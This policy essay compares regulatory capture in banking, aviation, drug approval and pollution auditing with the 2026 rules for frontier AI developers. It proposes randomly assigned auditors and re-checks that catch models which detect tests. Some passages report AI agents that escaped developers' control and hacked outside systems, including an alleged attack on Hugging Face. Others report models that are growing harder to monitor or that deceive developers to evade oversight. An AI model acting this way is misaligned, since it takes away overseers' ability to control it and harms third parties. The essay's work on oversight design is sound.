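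Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank, was the largest source of fees for its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It provided up to 15% of the agency's fee income, according to a 2010 review by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A Senate investigation later counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners had found at the bank in five years. The agency seldom forced the bank to fix them. In September 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the OTS. Banks under stricter regulators also failed in the crisis, so a tougher agency might not have saved Washington Mutual.

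### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular short-haul jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, and call the new version the 737 MAX.

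Updating an old design was quicker than starting again, and it could also save airlines money on training. If the MAX flew enough like earlier 737s, pilots of those planes could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing was so confident of this that it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots did need simulator training.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

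The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in its final report on the 737 MAX (2020), showed how Boeing's wish to avoid extra pilot training affected what it told the FAA. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. In 2016, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that the system could now act at low speed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial.

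The FAA might have found the problem if its own engineers had done more of the checking. It has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to examine every part of an airliner. Early in the MAX project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

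The House committee found that working for Boeing affected how these FAA representatives did their jobs. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the representatives knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

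On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA sent pilots instructions and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

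The first theme in the committee's report was the pressure to compete with the A320neo. Competition alone can't explain the crashes, since Airbus faced it too and had no comparable disaster. The delegation system mattered because it relied on Boeing employees to resist the commercial pressure on their own employer. Concern for reputation was also a limited safeguard. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than simulator training would have, but the prospect of such a loss didn't lead the company to fix MCAS in time.

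In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It still lets manufacturers' employees work on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA must now approve each of them and can fine managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's input, and their employees have whistleblower protection. In February 2024 an expert panel the act created reported that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against employees who work on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still affect their pay and layoff ranking.

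### Deadlines and conflicting duties

A regulator that has no rivals and does its own checking can also come under pressure. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on new drugs by fixed deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at any other time. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

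Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would bring more of them close to the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer. The larger problem is that companies withdraw few drugs, so the true ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. The study gives some reason to worry about a law that lets a developer release a model automatically if evaluators haven't finished by a deadline.

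The Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling, had conflicting duties. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and enforced safety rules on their drilling. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. One inspector inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with the company and reported no violations, according to a 2010 report by the Interior Department's inspector general.

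On April 20, 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of nearly five million barrels of oil. The national commission blamed the companies' decisions for the blowout, but also found that the Minerals Management Service, which both collected oil revenue and enforced safety rules, had paid less attention to safety because of its interest in revenue. Within weeks of the accident, the government began splitting these two jobs between separate offices. A government that wants its AI developers to beat China's may similarly need to separate the officials who promote the industry from those who inspect it.

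### A remedy tested in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Until recently, they hired and paid the auditors themselves. The rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000. This suggests some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

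Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new rules (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed average of 45,000 rupees |
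| Who re-checked the readings | In practice, hardly anyone | Independent engineers, for a random 20% of readings and without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, higher pay for auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks |

The researchers also had engineers re-check some of the factories that remained in the old system, to find out how honest its auditors were. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported readings just below the limit for 73% of the factories, while the engineers found such readings at only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a factory was complying.

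Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Factories had good reason to take an honest report seriously, since the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment.

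Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments mattered, but all the auditors under the new system started receiving them at the same time. The researchers think the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random throughout the state, with factories paying a fixed price.

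### Who should audit AI developers

If governments license private bodies to test AI models, as Amodei has suggested, and let each developer choose among them, the testers will be in much the same position as New York's garages. An agency could instead assign testers to developers at random. This would protect less well than it did in Gujarat, which could draw on dozens of audit firms. Perhaps only a few organisations can test a frontier model, so a tester would expect to meet the same developer again. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing a tester over a bad report. Developers should also be unable to switch regulators the way Countrywide did.

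Evaluators chosen by a developer can still be honest. Anthropic gave METR access to its data, and METR criticised the company's risk report. When there are few evaluators and the public is paying close attention, a reputation for independence may be worth more to an evaluator than one developer's goodwill. If Becker and Milbourn are right, this incentive to stay independent will weaken as more evaluators enter the market and compete for the same few clients.

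Developers can fund audits without paying the auditors directly. They could pay a levy based on revenue or computing power into a central pool, and the agency would use the pool to pay auditors a fee it had set in advance. The fee has to cover the cost of running the tests, and one well below that cost would be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. Paying the levy shouldn't entitle a developer to a decision by a set deadline, given what may have happened at the FDA. Evaluators can also depend on a developer for access to its models or for free computing power, so the law would need to guarantee both.

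Some AI tests are easier to re-check than pollution because a developer can store an exact copy of the model. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on that copy without telling the first team which ones. This would expose an evaluator who had skipped or misreported a test, but both teams could still miss the same danger. To measure skill too, the agency could occasionally give evaluators a model with a planted fault, as Anthropic did in its hidden-objective experiment. It could then base pay or future assignments on who found the fault.

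Re-checks also have to account for products that can detect a test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that data from Volkswagen's cars on the road were more reliable than laboratory tests because the cars could detect a laboratory test. An AI evaluator could similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use.

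Boeing's representatives had information that the FAA needed, but it stayed inside the company. An AI evaluator should therefore be able to send its full results to the regulator without the developer's permission, and the regulator should be able to delay a release because of them. The public could receive a shorter version. Anthropic may have been right to redact METR's evidence before publication, but a regulator that can protect secrets should still receive such details.

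## What AI rules require in 2026 and which competitors they reach

By December 2026, frontier developers had to follow binding AI rules in the European Union and California, and New York's were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress had passed nothing comparable, but in June federal officials had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. Anyone who puts one on the EU market must document how it works, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.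 The European Commission can add smaller models to this group.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they were already selling. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrections and have models taken off the market, according to Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A recent amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later, but the new powers over general-purpose models started on time.

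Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter calls for a safety framework and, in most cases, an outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in another way.

So far, regulators have enforced the rules only by asking companies questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients but gives the date as September 1. The accidents at American developers then became the rules' first test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter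 #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Its signatories also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

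### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and, every three months, send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

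SB 53 turns a large developer's own promises into legal duties, because the developer can be fined for breaking its framework. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law could also encourage vague promises, which are harder to break.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. They also added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 and then removed them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

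Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if it materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack isn't known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the deception condition.

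New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the main differences. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. A levy on large developers will fund the office, so its budget won't depend on any one company's approval.

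New York's RAISE Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York, like California, dropped compulsory audits and lowered the fines during negotiations. Illinois has since approved SB 315, a bill that requires third-party audits.

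CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all nine require developers to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The strictest American proposals failed, and the laws that passed require measures similar to those leading developers were already taking. Such laws put more pressure on developers that had done less, and they make it harder for the leaders to drop those measures.

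### A lawsuit under older laws

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state had subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

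The complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet.

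OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If the problem is that widespread, that is also a reason for a rule that covers every lab.

The older laws could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misled customer as a separate violation. With a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have wide discretion and often award much less, so a developer can't easily predict what a violation will cost. The state also wants a court order to stop the risky activities, which could slow OpenAI's testing. Any such order would apply only to OpenAI, so its rivals could continue.

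### Congress and the fight over state laws

Two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill would impose duties that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, two senators proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

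None of this had become law by December. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two months later, Barmann noted that a comprehensive bill was still waiting despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

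The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists a proposal to override state laws, but Congress hasn't enacted it. A bipartisan draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

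An executive order can't cancel a state law, so California's and New York's AI laws remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The effect of an override on safety would depend on what replaced them. A federal law that required audits could be stricter than SB 53, but an override with no replacement would leave American developers with hardly any binding AI rules at home.

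### What Washington has done without a law

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House then considered requiring government review before release, according to CSIS. The order Trump signed on June 2 instead set up vetting for national security risks for up to a month before release, which developers could decline, Newsday reported. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

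On June 12, ten days after the order, the government went much further and used export controls to bar people who weren't American citizens from Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public access until July 1. Its revenue averaged about $126 million a day that quarter. If the two models had been bringing in 25% of that, 19 days without them would have cost roughly $600 million, or less if customers switched to its older models.

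The government can therefore stop a model within days. But export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, and officials didn't say in advance what a developer had to do to avoid them. A rule deters carelessness only if developers know what counts as careless. Rivals whose models stayed available could also have gained customers, as they could if a fine applied to only one developer.

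The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI and other developers. By the start of October, the inquiry looked likely to grow, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The FTC later confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Its main influence for now is therefore its power to demand documents and testimony.

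### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on September 29 calls for four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026) sets them out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
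3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense. It creates no legal duties or penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan's race model predicts that it won't slow developers down. Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu.

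The developer sets up all four layers of what looks like defence in depth. None of them prevents it from choosing and paying its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The second layer also works only if managers listen. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

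### What the fines are worth

A fine deters a developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as what the developer gains by breaking the rule. A developer that earns $50 billion a year earns about $4.2 billion a month.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
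| New York's RAISE Act, repeated violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| The September Senate bill | $250,000 per violation per day | Under 3 minutes a day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| White House accord | None | None |

Suppose the developer can gain $200 million by cutting its tests short and launching early. California's fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, unless the state could prove 200 separate violations. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 13%. If launching early were worth $1 billion, the EU's maximum would deter it only if that chance were above two thirds.

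The EU bases its maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If this developer's turnover was only $20 billion that year, the maximum falls to $600 million, and even certain detection would not offset a $1 billion gain. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum for a first offence.

Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, being barred from that market for about 55 days would cost it as much as the $1.5 billion maximum fine. The AI Office's power to remove a model may therefore be its strongest deterrent, provided developers believe the Office would use it even when European businesses depend on the model.

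The state fines have some value beyond their size, because journalists, recruits and other prosecutors can cite a definite violation, and investors can sue over false statements. But a manager who compares the fine with the gain from an earlier release will find little reason to delay.

### Disclosure, safety effort or speed

Most of the rules make developers disclose more. Fewer require extra safety work, and hardly any slow development.

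| Rule or action | Disclosure | Safety effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation and incident reports | Testing, risk reduction and security | No general limit, but the AI Office can remove a model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | No limit |
| June order | Government sees the model early | None required | At most 30 days, if the developer agrees |
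| Export controls | None | None required | Can halt access at once |
| FTC inquiry and California suit | Subpoenas for documents | A court could order safeguards | A court could stop risky tests |
| White House accord | Reports to the board | Four layers of controls | No limit |

The 30 days of early access might not delay a launch, since a developer can share the model while finishing its own tests. None of the binding AI laws includes a waiting period like the one Amodei wants.

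### Models that never leave the company

The EU's rules apply when a provider puts a model on the market and largely exempt research and testing before that, so they are poorly suited to accidents like those of 2026. The Commission can ask what a test accident implies about a company's other models, but it has less power over a model its developer never sells.

California and New York cover part of this gap. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments, but SB 53 lets the developer set another "reasonable schedule", and the summaries cover only the assessments it chose to make. Neither state requires an outsider to examine the model. The accord applies during training but isn't binding.

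Oversight is therefore weakest during internal use, when a developer may gain the most from speed. If a new model doubles the pace of research, the developer benefits from the first day it uses the model internally, months before any law that applies from release has much effect. Embedded evaluators would see such a model, which is one reason the FRONTIER Act would change more than the state laws do.

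### Open-weight and foreign models

None of these laws gives open-weight models a blanket exemption. SB 53 counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to the most powerful ones. But a rule can work only until the developer releases the weights, because nobody can recall the copies after that.

The laws also leave out some models and companies. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a safety framework in either state, however capable its model is. Under New York's law, a company that only hosts someone else's model isn't a frontier developer, so an American cloud company could serve a Chinese open-weight model to thousands of businesses without taking on any of the developer's duties.

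Foreign developers fall under the EU Act if they offer their models in the EU, and under New York's law if they make them available in the state. These laws are harder to enforce against developers with no local presence. A regulator can fine OpenAI and expect payment, because the company has offices, customers and investors within reach. A Chinese developer with no staff or property in New York may ignore a $1 million penalty, and blocking its website wouldn't remove the model from computers that already have it.

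The size of this gap depends on how good the foreign models are. If a rule held back American releases by 90 days, the 93-day lead Raschka measured over Kimi K3.1 Pro would almost disappear, at least at first. The 6-to-12-month lead Amodei estimates would leave more room for delay. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might advance more slowly if new American models came out less often.

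### China's own rules

China also regulates AI, though mainly for other purposes. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow strict content rules. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

These rules give Chinese officials considerable control over when a chatbot launches, so Chinese developers face regulation too. But the rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, and exempt research and development that hasn't reached that public. They therefore don't cover models that developers use only internally, and they do little to restrict foreigners who download Chinese models.

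That may change. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Standards that covered training would go further than the EU's in this respect. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay isn't policy, and officials haven't published the standards. Still, the announcement and the essay both weaken a claim behind much of the opposition to American rules, that China would never accept limits.

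### The California effect

Countries have sometimes spread safety rules without a treaty. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict standards in a large, rich market can spread to others, which he called the California effect. His main example was California's limits on car emissions, which were tighter than those in the rest of the United States. Manufacturers built cleaner cars to keep their customers in California. They then had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and other states adopted those limits.

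The effect of European rules outside Europe depends on whether a company would rather make one product than two. Suppose it costs a developer $300 million to make a model safer for Europe, and $500 million to train and maintain a separate, less safe version for everyone else. The developer will sell the safer version everywhere. But if it can meet the European rule by switching on a filter for European users, it will probably do only that.

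Duties that affect training are therefore more likely to spread than duties that affect use. Removing dangerous material from the training data, for example, changes the model for everyone. But a developer can withhold a product from a strict market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its Llama models that handle both images and text out of the EU. Carmakers that wanted Californian customers, by contrast, had to meet the state's exhaust standards.

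Standards can also converge downwards. New York dropped its audit requirement and cut its fines as it moved closer to California's law. The California effect depends on a government keeping the stricter standard, and it works poorly against developers that don't need that government's market. The EU, for example, has little leverage over a Chinese company that earns its money at home and releases its model weights for free.

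### Inspecting foreign ships

Shipping offers a precedent for regulating foreign companies that a government can't supervise where they are based. Many shipowners register their vessels in countries that enforce safety rules loosely. In 1978, the Amoco Cadiz, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off the coast of Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports, whether or not the countries where they were registered had accepted the relevant treaties.

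Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. A ship that earns $30,000 a day loses $300,000 in a ten-day detention, so the owner has a reason to repair it before it arrives. The countries also share their findings and inspect risky ships more often, which makes it harder for an owner to avoid inspection by choosing another port.

Cloud companies that run models for customers are the closest thing AI has to ports. A government could forbid them from hosting a powerful model, whatever country the model came from, until an outside body had tested it. Open-weight models would be the easiest to inspect, because an examiner can download the whole model without the developer's cooperation. British and American government testers have already examined Kimi K3.

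This would protect ordinary businesses better than it would stop criminals, who can run a stolen or downloaded model on their own machines. It would also miss models that a foreign developer uses only internally. An agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad can attack computers anywhere without passing an inspector, whereas an unsafe tanker has to come near a coast to pollute it.

### What countries would need to check

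To limit internal development everywhere, governments would need an agreement and a way to detect cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide. A training run using 100,000 chips that each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would need 140 megawatts, which is more than the average combined demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal such a site, and chip manufacturers' sales records would help inspectors estimate how much computing power a country had.

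An outside observer couldn't tell whether those chips were training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would need tamper-resistant records of what the chips had done, and permission to repeat a random sample of the work to check the records. They would also need to visit sites at short notice. Both sides would want to protect military and commercial secrets, so they would have to agree in advance on what inspectors could take away.

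Inspectors also have to visit often. If a secret training run takes four months and they visit twice a year, a country could finish one between visits. Monthly checks would leave much less time for cheating. A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow what needs 9 × 10²⁶ today. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, or agree to test what models can do as well as counting the computing power used to train them.

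Governments are far from this. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes the November elections have made Washington more open to one. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a body could begin by collecting reports of incidents that cross borders. Governments have a direct interest in sharing these reports, and developers wouldn't have to reveal how they train their models.
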